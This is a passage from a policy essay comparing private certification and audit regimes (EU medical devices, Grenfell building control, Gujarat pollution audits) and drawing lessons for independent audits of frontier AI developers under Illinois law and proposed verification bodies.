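The comparison may also understate the difference. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors hardly use new devices until they see trial results. A faulty device that few patients receive may never cause enough harm to trigger an alert.

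The study makes it likely that the European system let more unsafe devices through, but it can't show how much of the difference came from using private certifiers. A direct test would compare the evidence that certifiers accepted with what the FDA required, but researchers couldn't get the certifiers' evidence, and without it outsiders can't tell a strict certifier from a lax one. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) had to use Austrian insurance assessments as a substitute. In an earlier British study, Heneghan and colleagues asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the certifier's name and the clinical data. Only four supplied them, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*.

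### Fewer certifiers and a long queue

After the PIP scandal, European governments began inspecting the certifiers more seriously. Teams from several countries and the European Commission examined them together, so a national authority could no longer quietly protect a firm it had appointed. By April 2014 they had carried out five mandatory joint assessments, one of which ended in a negative decision, according to FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices*.

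Yeo (2015) reported in *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* that the number of certifiers for ordinary medical devices then fell from 73 to 63 in a year. Some couldn't meet the new rules, some left after an inspection, and others merged. The mergers make it hard to say how many of the ten left because of poor work. But firms that had kept their status for years under the old supervision lost it or gave it up soon after closer scrutiny began.

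A much stricter law took effect in May 2021, and every certifier had to apply for approval again. Only 18 had the new approval at the end of 2020. The table shows running totals from the *Medical Device Survey 2023* (2024) by Team-NB, the certifiers' trade association. The applications and certificates are those Team-NB's members reported.

| Year | Certifiers approved under the new law | Applications to date | Certificates to date |
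|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |

By the end of 2023, manufacturers had submitted three applications for every certificate issued. Many of their devices had certificates under the old law that were due to expire in 2024. Hospitals risked losing products they depended on, so the EU extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. The shortage of certifiers therefore kept devices on sale under the weaker rules that the new law was supposed to replace.

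The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the queue partly to manufacturers who were unprepared and submitted incomplete evidence. The Commission found that the law was making devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost, and that the slow approval of certifiers had reduced certification capacity. By then the EU had approved 51 certifiers.

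The shortage has since eased. Certificates under this law and its companion law on diagnostic tests reached 16,453 in 2025, and certifiers have cut staff because they have less work, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Certifiers had hired for a peak in demand that the law created by making so many old products apply within a few years. A more gradual schedule, starting only once enough certifiers were ready, would have required fewer of them.

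### American reviewers whose work the FDA repeated

The United States has tried outside reviewers on a smaller scale. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers of many low- and moderate-risk medical devices have been able to send their applications to an approved private firm for review. The firm sends a recommendation to the FDA, which has 30 days to make the final decision. The manufacturer pays the firm instead of paying the FDA's fee, which was about $24,000 in fiscal 2025.

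Few manufacturers have used the programme. Only about ten firms conduct reviews under it, and in recent years they have handled a small percentage of the applications for devices of this kind. Their reviews were also uneven. FDA staff found gaps in many of them and routinely reviewed the same applications again, so a manufacturer could pay for an outside review and still have to wait for the agency's. In 2016 the FDA promised the industry that it would train and audit the reviewers and publish each one's record, to end the routine repeats.

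A related programme, which let approved firms inspect device factories in place of the FDA, did even worse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that outside firms had completed only five independent inspections between March 2004 and January 2008. A manufacturer had little reason to pay for an inspection when the FDA would do one for free, perhaps years later.

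The FDA's second reviews protected patients from weak outside reviews but removed most of the labour savings. An evaluator that has to repeat every review would do better to hire the reviewers itself. Outside certifiers save labour only if their work is good enough that the evaluator can check just a sample of it.

### Building control in England

Building control checks whether construction work meets legal standards, such as those for fire safety. Local councils in England once did nearly all of this checking. The Building Act 1984 let builders choose a private "approved inspector" instead, so councils had to compete for the work.

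On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding installed during a refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that the commercial interests of private inspectors conflicted with their duty to the public. It found that the National House Building Council, the largest private provider of building control, had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders used combustible insulation on tall buildings. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest in the process should carry out building control.

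But the local council approved the work at Grenfell, not a private inspector. The inquiry found that the council's building control department had failed in its duty and bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition. The council's surveyor testified that he was handling more than 100 projects at once. Grenfell is therefore evidence against relying on overstretched public inspectors as well as against competition.

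The cladding itself provides a stronger case against private certifiers. The British Board of Agrément, a private body that certified building products, had issued a certificate for the panels that was misleading about how they would behave in a fire. The inquiry found that the board was too willing to accommodate its customers, and that this helped the manufacturer's dishonesty succeed. The national accreditor, UKAS, had assessed the board for years without correcting these weaknesses, and the inquiry criticised its assessments for lacking rigour. Accreditation adds little if the accreditor trusts a certifier's procedures as readily as TÜV trusted PIP's.

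Parliament has stopped builders of tall residential blocks from choosing their own inspectors. Since October 2023 a public body, the Building Safety Regulator, has had to approve their designs before construction starts. By law it has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight on work to an existing one, but in 2025 many developers of new blocks waited nine months or more.

The regulator had taken over the decisions without enough people to make them. For each application it had to assemble a team that included inspectors borrowed from councils and private firms, which were short of staff themselves. Many applications also didn't show how the building would meet the rules. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee found that the delays were holding up new homes and the removal of dangerous cladding, so residents were living in unsafe buildings for longer.

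The government hired more staff, brought more of the work in-house and in January 2026 moved the regulator into a separate body. Decisions on new buildings became faster, but long waits for cladding repairs continued into 2026. A legislature that takes checks back from private firms should therefore hire and train the public staff before they become responsible.

### What made certifiers stricter

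No study has compared certifier regimes that differ in only one rule, so any explanation of what keeps certifiers strict rests on a few cases. The table lists the four conditions that seem to matter most.

| Regime | Private firms | Public checks on their work | Loss of approval | Liability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU devices before 2012 | Over 70 | Weak and uneven between countries | Rare | Untested |
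| EU devices since 2021 | 51 in late 2025 | Joint inspections by several governments | Real; every firm had to reapply | French courts have found a certifier at fault |
| US device reviewers | About ten | The FDA repeated many reviews | Possible | Largely untested, since the FDA decides |
| English private building inspectors before 2023 | Dozens | Little repetition of their work | Rare | Limited |

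Having few certifiers makes it harder for a company to find a lenient one and easier for a public body to know each certifier well. But the New York garages suggest that the number of certifiers matters less than how easily a customer can switch, and even two certifiers can compete for the same client.

Public re-inspection seems the most useful of the four, because it can catch both careless certifiers and those afraid to lose business. The inspectors have to examine the products or the raw records, not just the certifier's paperwork. An official who had asked PIP's supplier for its delivery figures would have tested both PIP and TÜV.

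The threat of losing approval becomes credible only when an authority has carried it out. The European inspections led to withdrawn approvals, and some firms left without waiting for a decision. UKAS could also withdraw the British Board of Agrément's accreditation, but certifiers have little reason to fear a power that their accreditor is reluctant to use.

Injured people can sue a certifier even if the accreditor does nothing. Lawsuits are slow, as the PIP case shows, and their outcome depends heavily on how the law defines a certifier's duties. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal held that a private building inspector did not owe flat owners the duty that the law places on those who build homes. If a certifier has to check only procedures, it can miss a dangerous product without breaching its legal duty.

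### Certifying AI developers

A certifier for frontier AI would have no settled standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are nascent. If a law told certifiers to confirm that a model was "safe", each would have to invent its own test, and developers would have a strong incentive to prefer the easiest one.

Certifiers could still check narrower claims, such as that a developer ran the tests it promised, that employees cannot copy a model without permission, and that somebody with authority reviewed the results before release. Established methods exist for auditing computer security. A certificate should list what the certifier checked, without giving a verdict on the model as a whole.

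Certifiers could also run checks on AI developers like the one that would have exposed PIP. Suppose a developer used 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, but its declared training, testing and customer services account for only 70 million. The other 30 million may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments, or they may have gone to an undisclosed model. The certifier should get the total from the data centre's owner or electricity records, since the developer could alter its own records. An independent total is harder to get when the developer owns the data centre.

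AI certifiers would also have very few potential clients. If three certifiers divided six developers equally, each would have two, and losing one would mean losing half its income. TÜV could have dropped PIP with a negligible loss of revenue. An AI certifier would find it much harder to fail a client, unless it had other business or someone other than the developer chose the certifier.

With only three certifiers, the accreditor would also hesitate to remove one, because doing so would eliminate a third of the capacity and leave two developers without a certificate. The EU faced this problem on a larger scale and extended its deadlines. An AI accreditor could suspend a certifier from one kind of work at a time, as some European authorities did when they narrowed a certifier's scope. The public evaluator should keep enough staff to take over the urgent reviews for a few months.

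At least at first, private certifiers would recruit from the same small group of experts as the public evaluators and the developers, rather than add to it. On the earlier estimate of 8 to 20 reviewers for each company, reviewing six developers would take 48 to 120 people. If certifiers hired many of them from public evaluators at higher salaries, the evaluators would lose the people who could tell whether the certifiers were doing good work.

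Frontier models also change much faster than implants. PIP's design certificate was valid for five years, whereas a developer may alter a model's safeguards within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A certifier would need to hear about each important change and have enough staff to review it quickly, which makes the shortage of experts worse.

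Certifiers are most useful for security and record-keeping, the work Stein and colleagues assign to them. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a separate body that can revoke accreditation. Both would need staff who have done such audits themselves, so the public evaluator should carry out the first audits, publish its method and let private firms repeat it under supervision.

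If too few competent auditors exist when Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, the state could accept weak audits or postpone the requirement, as the EU postponed its rules for medical devices. It could avoid both by requiring audits only of security and record-keeping at first, then adding each further subject once at least two auditors had passed a public inspection in that subject.

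## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

A competent auditor may still write a false report if the company it audits can hire a more lenient one next year. Under the usual arrangement, called auditee-pays, the company chooses the auditor, pays it and often sees the report before anyone else. Regulators have long suspected that this makes audits unreliable, but they rarely know what an honest audit would have found. Researchers in Gujarat, India, tested this suspicion by having the auditors' measurements repeated and changing the rules for half of the audited companies.

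### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's high court ordered the state's dirtier industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the court's scheme, auditors needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

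*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors, plants and officials nevertheless all considered the system unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

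The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

A plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average fee stayed the same.

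### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The clearest results are for particulates, the fine matter that comes out of a boiler's chimney. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, and that 73 percent were in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit.

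The back-checks didn't bunch in the same place. Only 19 percent of them fell in the narrow band, and 59 percent were above the limit. Honest readings could bunch just under the limit if plants cleaned their smoke only enough to stay legal, since filters are expensive, or if a regulator friendly to industry set the limit just above what most plants already emitted. But in either case the back-checks would have bunched there too. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found, probably because writing down a safe number cost less than taking a sample.

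| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks found there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

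The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

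Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on them. Even an accurate AI audit would probably have little effect on a developer if it led to no penalty.

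The new rules cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. In January 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors and checks on their work official policy, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. The experiment lasted only two years, so the effect may be smaller in the long run, for example if auditors start to collude with the people who check their work.

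### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, flat pay and back-checks together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them had the largest effect. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change on a separate group and measure its effect reliably.

The changes probably also depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, a flat fee doesn't stop them from looking for a lenient one. If they can't choose but nobody checks the results, an auditor can keep the fee and invent the numbers, or sell the plant a good report. And even an honest auditor can't do the laboratory work for a fee that doesn't cover it.

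There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new rules, relative to the others. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else about that season could have contributed. Auditors also reported more accurately at their clients under the old rules after one of those plants was back-checked, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

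### Evidence on payment, choice and supervision

Credit ratings show the effect of payment alone more clearly. In 1970, Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds, while its rival Standard and Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard and Poor's also started charging companies, and then the difference disappeared. Standard and Poor's raised its ratings only for weaker bonds and those likely to bring in higher fees, as we would expect if it wanted to please customers.

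In the New York emissions tests, where drivers choose their garage, garages with more competitors passed more cars. The state limits what a garage can charge, so garages have little room to compete on price. Bennett and colleagues also found that newly opened garages used leniency to win customers. If a legislature fixed AI auditors' fees but let developers choose among them, new audit firms could likewise win clients by being lenient.

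Some evidence on supervising auditors comes from accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Many of these firms are foreign, and some countries, including China, refused to let the inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

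The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, so the threat of inspection probably caused the later difference between them. Countries that keep inspectors out may also differ in other ways, and more warnings don't prove that each warning was right. Still, supervision seems to help even when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they did here.

Inspections of this kind work only if the auditor doesn't know in advance which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and staff used the lists to revise old audit files. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

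British financial regulators can commission an audit and make the company pay for it. Under a law passed in 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a bank or other financial firm. The authority sets the questions and either approves the firm's choice of reviewer or appoints one directly. A small regulator can therefore use specialists for a few months without keeping them on its payroll.

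No study has compared the accuracy of these reviews with that of ordinary audits. In one well-known case, a reviewer chosen by the regulator was willing to deliver bad news. The consultancy Promontory found in 2016 that Royal Bank of Scotland had widely mistreated struggling small businesses. The FCA published only summaries of the report, and the public could not read the full text until a parliamentary committee released it more than a year later, in February 2018.

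### When honesty pays

An auditor's choice resembles the choice of a company deciding whether to take a shortcut. Let B be what the auditor gains from a false report, usually the profit from keeping the client. Let q be the chance of a back-check, c the chance that the back-check exposes the false report, and L what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest when:

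q × c × L ≥ B

Suppose a false report would bring an auditor $200,000 in repeat business, but losing its accreditation would cost it $2 million. If the report has a 20% chance of being back-checked, and a back-check has a 60% chance of exposing the lie, the auditor's expected loss from lying is $240,000, which is more than it would gain. If the regulator halves the number of back-checks, the expected loss falls to $120,000 and lying becomes profitable.

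The parts of the Gujarat package affect different terms of this formula. Back-checks raise q. Random assignment lowers B, because the plant can't reward the auditor by hiring it again. The plant could still offer a bribe or a job, but if that were worth only $50,000 in the example, about a 4 percent chance of a back-check would be enough. A fee above the auditor's costs raises L by making the work worth keeping, and an accuracy bonus adds to what a dishonest auditor stands to lose.

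The formula is less encouraging for AI if developers choose their own auditors, because there are so few developers. If an auditor has n clients of equal value and would lose all of them on exposure, L is n times B, and honesty pays only if q × c is at least 1/n. With q at 0.2 and c at 0.6, the auditor needs at least nine clients. A Gujarat audit team could have up to 15. If three auditors shared six AI developers equally, each would have two clients, so q × c would have to be at least 0.5. With c still at 0.6, the evaluator would have to back-check at least five of every six reports.

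A large accounting or consulting firm has much more to lose than its AI business, which should help keep it honest. But it can also gain more by pleasing a developer, because it has other services to sell. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. An AI auditor shouldn't sell anything else to the developers it audits.

### Why paying only for caught violations fails

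*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how paying auditors for each violation they find can fail to make them thorough. In the model, the government pays private regulators to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, and companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be.

Under a "bounty" scheme, a regulator earns money only when it catches an unsafe company. If it invests in inspection, companies notice and behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses the money it spent. The regulator therefore does better not to invest, and companies go back to taking risks. The scheme defeats itself because it doesn't pay for preventing violations, which is the main thing a good inspector achieves.

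Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" payments instead. The government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. In their main example, investing costs the regulator one unit and the government pays it 1.2 units. A regulator that doesn't invest catches no unsafe behaviour. The table shows what the regulator earns if companies behave safely only when it has invested.

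| Payment rule | Regulator invests | Regulator doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each violation caught | –1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 0 |

Investing is worthwhile only under the vigilant rule. At this price, investing is not worthwhile under either rule if companies take risks whatever the regulator does, so the model applies only where good inspection can change a company's behaviour.

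The government also needs another way to find out what the regulator missed, or it would pay good and bad regulators alike. Bova and colleagues accept that the government therefore has to keep a strong monitoring capacity of its own. Back-checks, incidents and whistleblowers could each supply part of the information. The Gujarat bonus was closer to a vigilant payment than to a bounty, because auditors earned it for accuracy even when the plant was clean. It also gave them no reason to invent violations.

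A central pool could pay AI auditors part of each fee immediately and the rest two years later, unless someone had found a serious fault that the auditor should have caught. This would give the auditor a reason to play down any fault found later, so someone else would have to decide whether the auditor had been careless.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires independent audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

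These rules prevent the crudest abuses, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and then give next year's contract to another firm. Gujarat's old system recertified auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, yet they still falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed contains neither safeguard.

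The audit also covers only whether the developer has complied with the Act, which largely means following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

The state will struggle to find out whether an auditor has been honest. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, though the developer must keep it until five years after it stops deploying the model. The senate's version also let developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. Such rules protect trade secrets, but a back-checker needs to see what the first auditor saw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier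 AI* (2026) warns that giving the developer too much control over an assessor's notes and records can undermine the assessor's independence.

In the formula, q is close to zero because the state does no back-checks. The state doesn't accredit auditors, so L is mostly the damage to an audit firm's reputation if a journalist, whistleblower or court exposes the firm. Reputation may matter more here than it did in Gujarat, because the press will read these reports closely and the lead auditor has to sign them. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with only a few auditors, but they add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without public supervision.

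Illinois has until 2028 to improve this arrangement and needn't replace all of it. The legislature could give the state the right to read full reports, keep a list of approved auditors and remove firms from it, and pay specialists to repeat a random fifth of each audit.

### Licensed private verifiers

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious role for private firms. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the results that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to make sure they do. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods.

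Private regulators might keep up with the technology better than a government department can. But AI companies are their customers, so competition may reward leniency, as it did among device certifiers. The government has to watch the private regulators closely and withdraw the licences of those that fail, so it still needs its own experts, though perhaps fewer.

American lawmakers have taken up a version of this idea, called an "independent verification organization". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws and bills. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets an organisation apply for official recognition as a verifier but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers. Two federal proposals, the FRONTIER AI Act,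 introduced in July 2026, and the draft Great American AI Act, would require assessments of frontier models every six months. The draft Great American AI Act would also have CAISI (now CAISSI) license the verifiers.

Under the draft, a verifier that finds a developer breaking the rules would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the developer or penalise it. Under Illinois's law, a bad report does not automatically go to an enforcer. Notifying enforcers is valuable because Gujarat's plants responded only when penalties were likely.

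Other features could make verifiers less honest. The draft protects them from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which lowers L for an auditor that is merely careless. Some protection makes sense, because a developer could otherwise silence a critical auditor by threatening to sue. Congress could block suits by the developer while letting injured members of the public sue. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as evidence in its defence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part but also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

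The centre would also be a weak supervisor at present, since it is short of staff, has no permanent director and can't publish its assessments. A verifier with allies in the White House might not worry about losing its licence.

Developers disagree about who should choose the auditors. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let each developer hire its own auditor. Fathom has spent two years promoting independent verification, but it acknowledges that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones for catastrophic risks.

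### A central body that assigns auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, is the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. It would have Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could not choose their auditors or pay them directly.

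Because the fees would be voluntary, a developer unhappy with its auditors could stop paying. The clearinghouse would therefore have a reason to keep its contributors content, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision did with banks that could leave its supervision. A compulsory levy would remove this danger. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes that an independent nonprofit run the pool, with advice from industry and civil society. This would keep a developer from paying its own assessor, but if contributions were voluntary, developers could still reduce the total funding.

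Someone also has to check the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a verifier can't credibly certify its own staff, methods or status. They want a separate body to decide which verifiers qualify and to withdraw that status when necessary. It would receive the full report of every evaluation, including the confidential parts. Illinois doesn't guarantee any state body that access. If a company disputed a finding, a second group of verifiers would examine it. This second review is based on Britain's skilled-person reviews, except that a common fund would pay for it.

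A body that checks auditors has to redo some of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If it only read the auditors' reports, it would make the same mistake as the accreditors that trusted paperwork from device and building certifiers.

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, through a network of independent evaluation organisations whose launch Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced. A common standard can help a small nonprofit refuse a contract that would limit its independence, because the nonprofit can point out that its competitors would refuse too. But the network can't compel a developer to accept the standard's terms, and the developer can hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted it. A legislature could solve this by accepting only audits that meet the standard. The EU may write its own rules. In June 2026, its AI Office asked experts what independence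 and qualifications it should require of outside evaluators (European Commission's *Call for participants*, 2026).

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but rarely in practice |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool, at a flat rate | Engineering colleges, by repeating a fifth of readings |
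| US company accounts | The company | The company | A public board, by inspecting some audits |
| UK skilled-person review | The regulator appoints or approves | The firm under review | The regulator |
| Illinois AI audits | The developer | The developer | Nobody in particular |
| Proposed federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through the clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |

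### Random assignment with few auditors

Gujarat's scheme had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Frontier AI has far fewer. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many evaluators and developers also share friends and ideas about which risks matter, so even an auditor chosen at random may share much of the developer's outlook.

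Conflicts of interest reduce the pool further. Suppose there are three auditors and six developers, and each auditor has a conflict with two of the developers. Each developer could then use only two auditors on average, and some might have just one, so their auditor would not be chosen at random. With five auditors and the same share of conflicts, the average would be more than three.

Random assignment can still help when the pool is small. Suppose there are six developers and three auditors, one of them lenient. If developers choose freely, all six could hire the lenient auditor, but if a public body randomly assigns two developers to each auditor, only two will get it. However, developers can win over three firms much more easily than 42. A developer that expected to meet the same auditors repeatedly could offer all of them consulting work or jobs for their staff. The rules should therefore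 forbid such payments and make auditors wait before working for a developer they have audited.

Annual rotation would also waste a lot of scarce time. If an audit team needs three months to learn how a developer's systems work, it spends 25 percent of a one-year assignment learning, but only about 8 percent of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Three years seems a reasonable compromise for AI, provided the developer can't end the assignment early or influence the next draw.

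The fee has to cover the cost of the work. The earlier estimate was 8 to 20 reviewers per company. At $350,000 each, a full year's review would cost $2.8 million to $7 million per developer, or $17 million to $42 million for six. Even $7 million is 1.4 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer under the state laws.

The public evaluator could do the back-checks with a very small team. If six audits a year each examined 20 separate claims, they would cover 120 claims, and back-checking a fifth of them would mean repeating the work on 24. If each repeat took two people two weeks, the total would be 96 person-weeks a year, or between two and three full-time staff. Back-checks are therefore among the ways a small body can influence a much larger amount of private work with the least staff time.

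But repeating an AI audit is harder than taking another sample from a chimney. The developer may have changed the model since the audit, and an interview can't be repeated exactly. In the earlier example, if the chance that a back-check exposes a false report fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected loss would drop from $240,000 to $120,000, the same as if the evaluator had done half as many checks. Developers should therefore have to keep a copy of the audited model and its logs until the back-check is over. Results also vary from one test run to the next, so a single different score is not evidence of dishonesty. The Gujarat researchers averaged several pollutants before judging an auditor, and an AI evaluator should similarly compare results over many tasks.

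Looking for bunching takes even less work. If a developer's framework sets a limit and its auditor reports dozens of results just under it, the evaluator should repeat those tests first. This would work only for audits that produce many numerical scores. Honest developers might also aim just below a limit, so only the repeated tests can show whether the auditor lied.

Until there are at least four or five independent auditors, the public evaluator should appoint each one itself, as British financial regulators can, and bill the developer through the common pool. If no single firm is free of conflicts of interest, it could choose individual specialists from several organisations. Appointing auditors this way gives officials more discretion than a lottery does, and companies or politicians might try to influence their choices. The evaluator should publish its reason for each appointment, and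 switch to random draws in each subject once enough auditors qualify in it.

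## Getting access, time and inspectors who stay independent

An evaluator may learn little if the developer decides what anyone can look at, even if the evaluator appoints an honest auditor, pays a fair fee and repeats a fifth of the work.

### What an evaluator has to see

Tests of a finished model show how it behaves with its safeguards on. If it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained to refuse. Testing a version trained without the refusals, which developers call a helpful-only model, can settle this. It also shows what a thief would gain by stealing the model, since the thief wouldn't have to keep the company's filters.

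The evaluator also needs the complete logs of the developer's own tests. Suppose a company tests a model's skill at designing weapons under five settings, gets scores of 20, 24, 31, 38 and 55 percent, and publishes only the 20 percent score. Readers would badly underestimate the model even though the published figure is accurate.

Records of internal use show which models employees run, what those models can change without permission, and how much computing power each project uses. Interviews show how the company makes decisions in practice. A rule may require the safety team to approve every release, but only the people involved can tell an inspector whether the team had two weeks or one evening to review it, and what happened the last time the team objected.

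Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part of a company that misleads people about the whole. An auditor might examine the best-behaved model while employees use a riskier one, or test settings that the company changes a week later. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. A company may protect its public product well but leave the research computers that store its models exposed. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

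Developers have good reasons to guard this material, but other industries have ways to share such secrets. Companies planning a merger, for example, let a separate team read sensitive files in a closed room. The evaluator must also protect its test questions, and Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on them without permission. UK AISI and Anthropic have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

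### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on this access. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several model versions, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | The tested system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
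| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, removable safeguards, sample logs, computing records, interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised chips |
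| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

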